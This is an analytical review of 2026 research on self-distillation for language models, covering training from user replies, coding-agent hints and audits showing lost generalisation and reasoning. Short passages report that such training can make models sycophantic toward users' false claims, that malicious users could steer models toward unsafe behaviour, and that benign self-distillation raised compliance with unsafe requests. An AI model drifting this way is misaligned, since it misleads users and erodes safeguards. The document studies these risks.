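Users rarely write rubrics, but they often object when an answer is wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) treats the next message in a conversation as evidence about the previous answer. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO.

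As in SDPO, the teacher is the same model with this reply in its prompt, here labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Training makes the words after "YES" less likely. The reply doesn't have to be classified as a complaint, a thank-you or a new request.

Replies that change the subject mostly have little effect. When a user asked for an email and then replied "What is 27*4?", the advantages throughout the email were close to zero. Other unrelated replies sometimes produced weakly positive advantages, so changing the subject can have the same effect in training as mild approval.

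The paper's theoretical argument, that the method implicitly maximises a user's hidden reward, is less convincing than its examples. The argument assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule when the user's reply is in its prompt, as the target of Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy does. Under that rule, a complaint about a wordy answer would make wordy answers more likely. In practice, the prompt, like SDPO's, leads the model to treat the reply as an instruction.

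### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for a revision. They removed conversations without a follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 replies. They also trained a model on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

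| Model | Training conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard requests | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | With feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | With feedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |

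Training on the conversations with feedback raised all of Qwen3-8B's scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Training on random conversations helped less. Two Olmo models gained less than two points on every test. The gains are modest, but the data is a by-product of ordinary use.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the training was off-policy, and the team couldn't correct for this without those models' token probabilities. Copying better answers doesn't explain the gains, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But such fine-tuning is a weak baseline, and the paper doesn't compare its method with training on revised answers or on a score for each reply.

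*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on another open-ended task. A model reads a conversation and describes the user, and a simulator then imitates the user from that description. A judge compares the simulated conversation with the real one, scores it from 1 to 10 and explains what the description missed. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.41. GRPO on the judge's scores raised this to 3.57, token-level self-distillation to 4.46, and training on revised descriptions to 4.95.

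Verbal feedback clearly did better than scores here, and using whole revisions did better than scoring tokens. But GRPO was at a disadvantage because the descriptions in a group usually got nearly the same reward.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn one user's preferences from the user's replies alone. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who preferred concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions, more than 95%. The trained model matched, and sometimes outperformed, the original model with the user's preferences written in its prompt.

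In a longer test, a simulated user introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each. They were about emojis, filler praise and heavy formatting. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones.

These tests show that the method adapts quickly to a clear and constant preference, but real users are harder to learn from. The simulated user commented on every answer and mentioned only the qualities in its profile, and the same model played the user and judged the results. Mehri and colleagues point out that simulated users tend to behave like one generic person, so a model that adapts to them may not adapt as well to real people.

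### When users want different things

Suppose two applicants make the same request and get the same cover letter. One replies that it should be shorter and the other asks for more detail. At a point where the letter could end, the teacher with the first reply gives ending a probability of 0.99, and the teacher with the second gives it 0.2. If both teachers were fixed and had equal weight, the policy with the lowest average reverse KL divergence would be

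$$\pi(v) \propto \sqrt{q_1(v)\,q_2(v)}$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the teachers' probabilities for token *v*. The policy would end the letter there with a probability of 0.83. Forward KL would give the plain average, about 0.60. Reverse KL favours whichever teacher is more certain, so a blunt comment may count for more than a polite one, even if just as many users hold each view. No developer chose that weighting.

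Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour too. This quick adaptation is useful when one person's taste changes, but it suggests that a shared model could follow whichever group of users replied most recently. The test is the closest published evidence on that risk. Average scores rose with the WildFeedback data, which mixes many users, but they can't show whether some users got worse answers.

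### Mistaken, malicious and flattering feedback

A token's advantage depends on how the user's reply changes the probability the teacher gives that token, whether or not the reply is true. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and the user insists that it is Sydney, a compliant teacher will give "Sydney" a higher probability. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "Sydney" even to users who never suggested it.

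*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines *sycophancy* as endorsing a false belief revealed in the user's prompt. Training on users' replies could also encourage sycophancy if users thank the model for agreeing and object when it corrects them.

There is little evidence on whether this happens. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, stayed at about 36.5% after training on WildFeedback. That is mildly reassuring, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model gives in to a user who insists. One simulated user disliked "sycophancy", but in that user's profile the word referred to phrases such as "Good question", and the judge had instructions to ignore factual correctness.

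Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback, and that a malicious user could steer a model toward unsafe behaviour over many interactions. They suggest including principles for interpreting replies in the teacher's prompt, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments include no malicious users.

Training on feedback from benign users can also make a model less safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3-14B was repeatedly self-distilled on feedback from a benign simulated user. The user praised the model's initial refusals, but its rate of compliance with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 64% in the off-policy version and 55% in the on-policy version.

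In the off-policy version, the feedback was generic advice of the kind a coach might give, so filtering out hostile comments would not be enough. Developers also need to run safety tests between rounds, because each comment may look harmless and the damage appears only after many updates.

### Hints inside a coding agent's run

An agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a comment may concern only one step. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company handles this when training its coding model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found" and carries on successfully, that one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward.

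When the model makes a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint into the teacher's prompt at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools. Cursor applies self-distillation to that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole run. Cursor says it used such hints for many behaviours, including coding style and communication.

The account is plausible, and it shows that a company uses the technique in a commercial model. We can't tell from it how well the technique works, because Cursor publishes no comparison with and without the hints and changed other things at the same time, such as using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

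### A diagnosis for each turn

Academic tests show that the choice of hint matters a great deal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, first tried the obvious method of showing the teacher a complete successful run of the same task. This made the agent worse than before training. The teacher rewarded actions that matched the demonstration, even when the agent was in a different situation that called for a different action.

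The HINT method gives the teacher a diagnosis of each turn. After a run ends, the policy rereads the whole run, including the outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each of its actions. The teacher then reconsiders one turn at a time. Its prompt contains the history up to that turn, the tool's reply, the final outcome and the diagnosis for that turn, but none of the later actions.

In one run, a customer-service agent invented a customer's name and looked it up when it should have asked for the name. The tool returned "user not found". Given only this reply, the teacher disagreed mainly with the invented name, but with the diagnosis it disagreed with looking anyone up at that point. Across all turns where the agent called the wrong tool, the diagnosis raised the share of the teacher's disagreement that fell on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

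The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B on customer service for a shop and an airline, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The agents in both customer-service tests trained only on customer service for the shop.

| What training uses | Shop | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Teacher with a full demonstration | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher with the tool's reply | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
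| Imitation of the action the comment suggests | 29.1% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| One reward per turn, derived from the comment | 31.4% | 17.5% | 60.1% |
| GRPO on the outcome | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

The methods in three rows use the same kind of comment in different ways. Turning the teacher's disagreement into one number per turn scored 8.7 points lower than HINT on WebShop, and imitating the suggested action scored 22.1 points lower. This is one of the more direct comparisons between a comment and a number derived from it, and it favours the comment, though the two alternatives each had only one training run.

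The diagnosis provides most of the benefit. Adding only the diagnosis to the teacher's prompt gave 33.9% on the shop tasks and 63.1% on WebShop. Also adding the tool's reply and the outcome raised these to 34.9% and 68.8%.

HINT beats GRPO by only 1.7 points on the 115 shop test tasks. A stronger argument for HINT is that it uses less compute. It needs one run per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and training took 4.87 GPU-hours instead of 9.60. Unlike GRPO, it can also learn when every run fails.

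An author checked 75 of the policy's comments by hand and judged 32% of them wrong or useless. Training still worked, presumably because a bad comment affects only the teacher's probabilities for one turn, whereas imitation copies the bad suggestion itself. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the method helps with mistakes the model can't recognise afterwards. A model can easily spot in hindsight that it invented a customer's name, but it would find it much harder to spot that a letter irritates an employer for reasons it doesn't understand.

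### Predicting how the environment will respond

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, start from the same weakness, that a tool's reply alone helps the teacher little. They train the model to predict the reply from the history and the action, rather than rewriting the reply as a diagnosis. The full method, SELF, uses no rewards and adds this prediction loss, with a weight of 0.2, to ordinary self-distillation on the tool's reply. Song and colleagues had used a similar extra loss for a critic's comments.

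SELF raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on the shop tasks from 27.2% to 38.7%, while SDPO raised it to 30.4% and GRPO to 33.3%. On AppWorld, where agents write code to complete tasks across several apps, SELF reached 32.1% and GRPO 28.6%. The next table shows how the weight of the prediction loss affects the teacher and the policy on the shop tasks.

| Weight of the prediction loss | Teacher's success rate | Policy's success rate |
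|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.1% | 36.5% |
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 35.7% |
| 1.0 | 44.8% | 34.2% |

Without the prediction loss, the feedback makes the teacher only slightly better than the policy. A model that can predict a tool's output evidently makes better use of that output. But the second row shows that the best teacher doesn't produce the best policy.

Prediction isn't enough on its own. When Guo and colleagues removed self-distillation and kept the prediction loss, the success rate on the shop tasks fell to 20.1%, below the untrained model's. Self-distillation also raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 73%.

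SELF's 38.7% and HINT's 34.9% may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues report the average success rate over four attempts, while Guo and colleagues say they count a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The second measure is normally higher, but the two papers give identical figures for several baselines, including 27.2% for the untrained model. One of the papers may therefore have mislabelled its measure.

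### Which advice should carry over

The hints for agents mostly concern mistakes that any user would want fixed, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. Comments on a cover letter mix such mistakes with personal preferences, and a developer has to separate the two before training.

| Comment on the letter | Where it applies | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| "The start date is wrong; I gave you the right one." | Any letter | The shared model |
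| "This opening could come from any applicant." | Most letters | The shared model |
| "I never call myself passionate." | This user's letters | The user's own settings |
| "Leave out my current job this time." | This letter | The conversation |
| "It's too long." | Unclear | Depends on the reason |

Rewriting comments as general advice, as Ye and colleagues do, would remove the reference to the current job but wouldn't reliably remove personal taste. For example, "Avoid the word passionate" sounds like a general rule, although only one applicant asked for it. The risk is lower in their experiments because the rubrics are based on the request, not on the requester's opinions.

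Mehri and colleagues describe a user's task and lasting behaviour in separate texts. In their test on 147 people with at least two conversations each, a simulator imitated a person better with a description of someone else's behaviour than with no description. A description drawn from another of the person's own conversations improved the imitation further, but only modestly. If feedback on writing is similar, much of it will apply to most users, and a smaller part will be personal but stable.

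A developer could keep the personal part as a short text that goes into the prompt when that user returns. This protects other users from one person's taste and lets the user read and correct the text, but storing it also creates a privacy risk. In one test, GPT-5.4 mini was given a conversation and had to pick which of four others was by the same person. It was right 44% of the time with the full conversations and 51% with only the descriptions of behaviour, compared with 25% for guessing.

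When an applicant says a cover letter is too long, the developer should train the shared model on that comment if the job advert asked for one page and the letter ran to two. If the applicant just likes short letters, the developer should save that preference in the applicant's settings. When the reason is unclear, the developer can have the teacher write other applicants' letters with and without the comment in its prompt, then ask those applicants which version they prefer. If they are evenly split, training the shared model on the comment would make the letters worse for about half of them.

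## Testing whether the guidance remains when feedback is removed

Suppose a developer has trained a model on thousands of comments about cover letters. The model should now write a better first letter for an applicant who sends only a request. Rising scores during training aren't enough to establish that it does, because scores can rise for other reasons. The table lists seven checks in the order a developer would set them up.

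| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove all feedback from the prompt | Crediting the model with help it still had |
| 2. Test on problems the model has never practised | Taking memorised solutions for a skill |
| 3. Train the baselines until they stop improving | Taking a faster start for a better result |
| 4. Train again with a teacher that gets no feedback, or feedback on some other problem | Crediting the comment with gains that have another cause |
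| 5. Test other kinds of task | Missing what the model has lost elsewhere |
| 6. Track the length and variety of answers | Missing damage that average scores hide |
| 7. Score answers with a judge that took no part in training | Taking one judge's preferences for quality |

Most of the evidence for these checks comes from 2026 studies of self-distillation. The October re-examination by Adhinarta and colleagues applies every check except the last, which matters less when a program does the scoring.

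### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) distinguishes between how much extra information helps a model when included in the prompt and how well a model trained with that information does when it sees only the question. In its experiments with Qwen3-4B, three kinds of extra information made the model much better at competition problems when included in the prompt. After training, models that saw only the question sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although they had not been given one.

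*PAST* (2026) proves that the two quantities can come apart completely. Suppose the task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same, and the policy picks each digit at random. It succeeds with a probability of 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The teacher sees the policy's finished attempt and repeats its last digit ten times, so the teacher always succeeds. When it scores the attempt, it recommends 1 everywhere if the attempt ended in 1, and 0 everywhere if it ended in 0. Each happens half the time, whatever digits came before, so the average recommendation *q̄* at every position is

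$$\bar q(1 \mid y_{<t}) = \tfrac{1}{2} = \pi(1 \mid y_{<t})$$

The policy already does this, so training changes nothing on average. The teacher succeeds by using a fact that isn't available to the policy when the policy needs it.

### New problems and longer training

SDPO's original LiveCodeBench scores came from problems the model had trained on, and only some of the test cases were new. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half of the problems as well and trained three models for 200 steps. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

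| Model | SDPO, practised problems, same tests | SDPO, practised problems, new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

New test cases for the same problems detected almost no memorisation, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the other half too, even if the model has memorised it. Only testing on new problems showed that SDPO's gains didn't carry over.

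There were only about 65 new problems, so GRPO's 3.7 points amount to two or three of them. SDPO's changes on the Qwen models are best read as no improvement, but the ten-point loss on Olmo is too large to dismiss.

The length of training affected which method did better on practised problems. After 80 steps, roughly where Hübotter and colleagues stopped, SDPO led GRPO by 48.6% to 43.8% with Qwen3-8B. GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps and finished at 50.9%, against SDPO's 48.9%. GRPO also overtook SDPO with Qwen3-14B, but SDPO kept its lead with Olmo. On new problems, SDPO was already doing poorly at step 80, so the longer training wasn't the cause. Its accuracy with Qwen3-8B was 30.1% at that point, slightly below the 30.6% before training, while GRPO's was 33.3%.

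Another hint of memorisation is that the model's programs varied less after SDPO than after GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues measured this by having Qwen3-14B write eight programs for each training problem and counting how many differed in structure. An average score doesn't measure variety, but a user who asks for several versions of a cover letter would notice the difference.

### Losses in other subjects

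Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five from the original SDPO study. The last two columns show the average change in the four subjects the model hadn't trained on.

| Trained on | Accuracy before | After SDPO | After GRPO | Other subjects, SDPO | Other subjects, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
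| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

On the subject they were trained on, models perform about equally with either method, at 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO. SDPO is clearly ahead in chemistry and GRPO in tool use. Whenever SDPO trained a model on a science, the model's performance on other subjects fell considerably.

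Training on tool use is the exception, where SDPO slightly raised the average in the other subjects and GRPO lowered it. This isn't much of a success for SDPO, because it made the model worse at tool use itself, and the small average gain combines rises in biology and chemistry with falls in physics and materials science.

Some of the losses vary widely between runs. After SDPO training on physics, tool-use accuracy averaged 12.5% with a standard deviation of 16.6 points, so the exact averages are not very reliable. Hübotter and colleagues had found hardly any forgetting after training on code, but they tested general abilities such as following format instructions. How much a model seems to forget depends on both the training task and the tests.

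### When the teacher doesn't need the solution

On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) is closely related to SDPO and is used for mathematics. Its teacher sees a worked solution to each problem. In the original experiments, the teacher also had the advantage of using Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the policy practised without it.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking switched off. Before training, accuracy was 19.3%.

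| Teacher | Solution to this problem | No solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.2% |
| Thinking off | 19.5% | 20.4% | 19.1% |

Providing the correct solution helped no more than providing a solution to a different problem, and providing no solution worked best. Nearly all the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. The trained models had learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 69.9% contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. Switching on thinking mode in the untrained model raises its score more than the training did, to 63.1%.

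*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit of OPSD, calls this pattern "reasoning arbitrage". After 100 updates, results were better with a teacher that saw only the problem than with one that also saw the solution. The difference was 15.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B it was 1.4 points, which could be chance.

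If the policy and the teacher start with the same parameters, use the same thinking mode and see the same prompt once the feedback is removed, their probabilities are identical and no training takes place. The developer then has to use irrelevant text as the control or vary something else. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) removes the solution from the teacher's prompt but keeps its thinking mode. According to Qiu and Agarwal, that study found that the solution explains only part of the improvement in some settings.

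### Does the update point toward higher reward?

Training runs are expensive, so Adhinarta and colleagues also examined single updates. If *J* is the expected reward on new problems, a small step of size η in direction *g* changes it by approximately

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J(\theta),\, g \rangle$$

The step therefore helps if *g* points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of *J*. *Cosine similarity* measures this, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

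There is one kind of teacher for which self-distillation must point the right way. Earlier work had assumed that the feedback-conditioned teacher resembles

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where the reward R is 1 or 0. This teacher multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor and leaves the relative odds among right answers alone. With β = 1, a policy that is right 25% of the time gets a teacher that is right 48% of the time. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that a step toward this teacher has exactly the direction of the policy gradient, with either forward or reverse KL. The teacher in Agrawal and colleagues' counterexample was better on average but changed the odds in other ways, and a step toward it could lower the reward.

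Real teachers didn't resemble the ideal one. The table compares updates from the practised coding problems with the GRPO gradient on the new ones.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.42 | +0.06 |

SDPO's updates hardly varied between runs, while GRPO's varied a great deal. Self-distillation gave a steady signal, as its supporters promise, but here that signal mostly didn't move the model toward higher reward on new problems.

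The measure predicts the results of training poorly. Olmo has the best SDPO value of the three models but declined the most. In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD on Qwen models had negative values, including those whose accuracy without thinking rose by more than ten points. The values describe only the first training step, and Adhinarta and colleagues trained for 200 steps.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, looked more closely, at single tokens. At a given point in an answer, they had the model continue many times from each plausible next token to estimate how often that token leads to success. The best local update raises token *j* in proportion to

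$$\pi(j)\,\big(P_{\text{success}}(j) - \bar P_{\text{success}}\big)$$

where the last term is the model's average chance of success from that point. They then compared this with the teacher's update. On reading questions, the average similarity for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.058 in wrong answers and 0.001 in right ones. In other words, the teacher gave a little useful guidance where the model was failing and almost none where it was succeeding. The best context for the teacher depended on the model. A summary of a correct solution nearly doubled the similarity for the 1.7-billion-parameter model but slightly lowered it for one with 0.6 billion.

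This is more favourable to self-distillation than the October result, but the two don't conflict. Armandpour and colleagues measured whether an update helps with the question at hand, while Adhinarta and colleagues measured whether it helps with other questions. Both found values close to zero in many cases. The practical suggestion is to distil mainly on failed answers. The measurement takes 45,000 to 200,000 extra rollouts per question, which is too many for everyday use.

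### Losing the habit of doubt

SDPO tends to suppress words such as "wait" and "hmm" in mathematics, possibly because the teacher has the solution in its prompt and so rarely needs to check anything. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems with varying amounts of help and counted how often the model used ten words that tend to signal doubt.

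| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers account for only part of the drop in doubt words, because the rate of doubt words per thousand tokens also fell, from 14.0 without help to 4.7 with the full solution.

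Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct answers that it had written without help, accuracy fell only to 51.0%. Every training answer was correct in both cases, so filtering for correctness would not have removed any of them.

The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating doubt, by training models on their own reasoning with only the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell for all four models. For example, a distilled DeepSeek model fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, a loss of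 six problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, a loss of four.

SDPO had a similar effect in mathematics. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems, GRPO raised its AIME 2024 accuracy slightly, but SDPO with full solutions cut it by about 40%. Removing the reasoning from the solutions made the drop smaller.

They attribute SDPO's success in chemistry to the small number of question types. A model can learn to answer such questions quickly and confidently, but varied problems require it to reconsider its reasoning. This is consistent with Adhinarta and colleagues' finding that performance fell outside the training subject. Chemistry also differed from competition mathematics in other ways, most importantly in that its questions were multiple choice.

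In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models in thinking mode with OPSD. Every model's average score over three competitions fell, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. In their best control, Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher did not have the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher did. Both training runs had the same limit on answer length, so that limit alone can't explain the loss.

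The cause may be how the teacher scores words that begin a correction. In one correct response, the teacher with access to the answer gave the word "but" a log-probability 12.7 lower than the policy did, making it about 330,000 times less likely. Training on that signal makes the policy less likely to reconsider, even where doing so led to a correct answer.

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training or better, but with a limit of 32,000 or more, most of them did worse. A developer who tests only with short limits would therefore miss the damage.

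It is uncertain how much of the loss comes from a lack of doubt. After training, words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per thousand tokens, and words for backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29. These small changes seem unlikely to explain a relative loss of up to 17% on their own, and Kaur and colleagues say they haven't established a cause.

Full solutions did more harm than final answers alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes the harm to the kind of privileged information used, not to self-distillation itself. If so, a remark that a letter's opening is stiff should be safer than a finished letter, because the writer still has to do most of the work, but none of these experiments tested such a remark.

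### Solving the problem without finding the mistake

Self-distillation needs a teacher that can both solve the problem and disagree with the policy where the policy went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal tested these abilities separately.

On 35 hard problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in twelve attempts, giving the teacher the solution raised its accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. The teacher also recovered more often from a faulty draft, continuing to a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the solution and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a draft was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty drafts, depending on the model's size. Some replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, so the figures slightly understate the teachers' performance. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter teachers flagged fewer faulty drafts with the solution than without it.

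Similarly, an editor with an excellent cover letter at hand can finish a weak draft well by copying from it, without noticing which sentence in the draft was stiff.

The token probabilities are no better at revealing errors. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) found that the teacher's score was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers on AIME 2025. Every version of training on that score did worse than GRPO. The score separated answers better in biology, where SDPO training succeeded. A developer can check how well the score separates answers before training by scoring a few hundred answers of known quality.

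*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Finding an error requires comparing the draft with the solution until something doesn't fit. A teacher that only assigns probabilities to the next token never makes this comparison, but it could do so by writing a critique.

Their repair has three steps:

1. A critic reads the problem, the solution and the policy's wrong answer. It quotes each faulty sentence and gives a reason.
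2. The teacher scores the answer with this critique in its prompt in place of the solution.
3. The policy learns from the difference in probabilities, as in other self-distillation.

The test compares the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches of text after correct sentences in the same answer. The table gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, for competition problems of medium difficulty. A useful teacher should react more strongly after an error (a positive first number) and make the policy's text there less likely (a negative second number).

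| In the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.21 / −0.09 |
| A critique by the same model | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.54 / −0.39 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.96 / −0.50 |

The critics had the same solutions to work from, so writing the critique is what made the information usable. Weaker critics succeeded less often. Qwen3-1.7B quoted text near a real error in about one in five answers, compared with about three in five for GPT-5.2. The smaller critics failed mainly because they paraphrased the answer instead of quoting it, or ignored the required format.

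The quotation and the reason in a critique both matter. On logic puzzles, the full critique lowered the probability of the faulty text by 0.62 standard deviations, the reason alone by 0.47 and the quotation alone by 0.16. The quotation mainly helped the teacher react in the right place. These results suggest that "The opening is stiff because any applicant could have written it" should train a model better than "The opening is stiff", though nobody has shown this for letters.

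Critiques also seem to restore some of the expressions of doubt that solutions suppress. Among the positions where a critique changed the teacher's predictions most, words such as "wait" and "but" became the top prediction at 23.9% of those following an error in a logic puzzle, compared with 7.7% of those following a sound sentence. With the solution in the prompt instead, the figure was 4.9% in both cases.

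### Which repairs survive training

To test whether critiques improve the policy, Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone reached 50.9%, and adding critiques from GPT-5-mini raised this to about 56.4%. Adding a solution-based teacher to GRPO instead gave a similar result, 56.7%. Using both the teacher and critiques reached 60.6%, or 59.3% when the model wrote its own critiques.

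These gains were on harder puzzles than the model had trained on, and self-critique added only 6% to the training time. But the test covers one kind of puzzle after 100 steps, and the critics always had access to a solution, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a cover letter.

Another repair, *Purified OPSD*, keeps the solution but discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution regardless of the policy's answer, and ties the target to the original model. Qiu and Agarwal compared it with standard OPSD, with both the teacher and the policy in thinking mode. After 100 updates, the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models on five competitions, while the standard version scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. A teacher without the solution would have changed nothing in this setting, so the solution contributed something. This is the audit's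 strongest result in favour of self-distillation.

Training directly on corrections worked less well. Qiu and Agarwal cut off wrong answers after the error, had the teacher write verified corrections from there, and fine-tuned the policy on them. The policy became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but after 48 updates it was worse at repairing errors than a policy trained with standard OPSD. When corrections replaced all the other training, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the five competitions fell by 7.3 points. The pilot had only 20 to 25 test questions, most of which the models could already solve, so it couldn't have shown a large benefit.

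Many developers would combine the teacher with a reward that judges answers, rather than rely on the teacher alone. Adhinarta and colleagues left out such combinations to study the distillation loss by itself. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) included them when comparing 16 ways to inform the teacher on three agent benchmarks. With the best kinds of information, GRPO plus self-distillation could beat GRPO alone and learned faster early on, though it could also overfit small datasets. The best predictor of success was how strongly the teacher reacted at the step where the agent went wrong. How much the information helped the teacher solve the task was an unreliable predictor, because leaked answers also help the teacher.

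### Checking the judge

Automatic scoring can be unreliable even in mathematics. Qiu and Agarwal had two language models review a sample of answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Excluding ambiguous cases, the reviewers judged between 16.4% and 64.6% of the answers correct, depending on which model had written them. The audit therefore used the reviewers' verdicts when comparing ways of choosing a continuation, and the reviewers were not told which method had produced each answer.

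Writing has no answer key, so the judge matters more. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o in both training and scoring, which weakens their tests of coaching. A second judge helps only if it is independent. Maniparambil and colleagues point out that, for some of their data, one of the two judges was the model that had first marked the errors, which left only one independent opinion.

They also measured how readily their judges accept mistaken criticism. For a quarter of the marked errors, they attached the stated reason to an unrelated sentence from a similar position in the answer and recorded how often the judges accepted it. A developer could do the same with letters by showing the judge a lively opening with the comment that it is stiff. If the judge often accepts such comments, its assessment of the trained model is unreliable.

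### How far the results reach

The evidence against self-distillation is strong, but it covers only mathematics, programming and science questions, where the teacher mostly saw a correct solution or one of the policy's own successful attempts. Adhinarta and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks that a program can check and accept that self-distillation has uses elsewhere.

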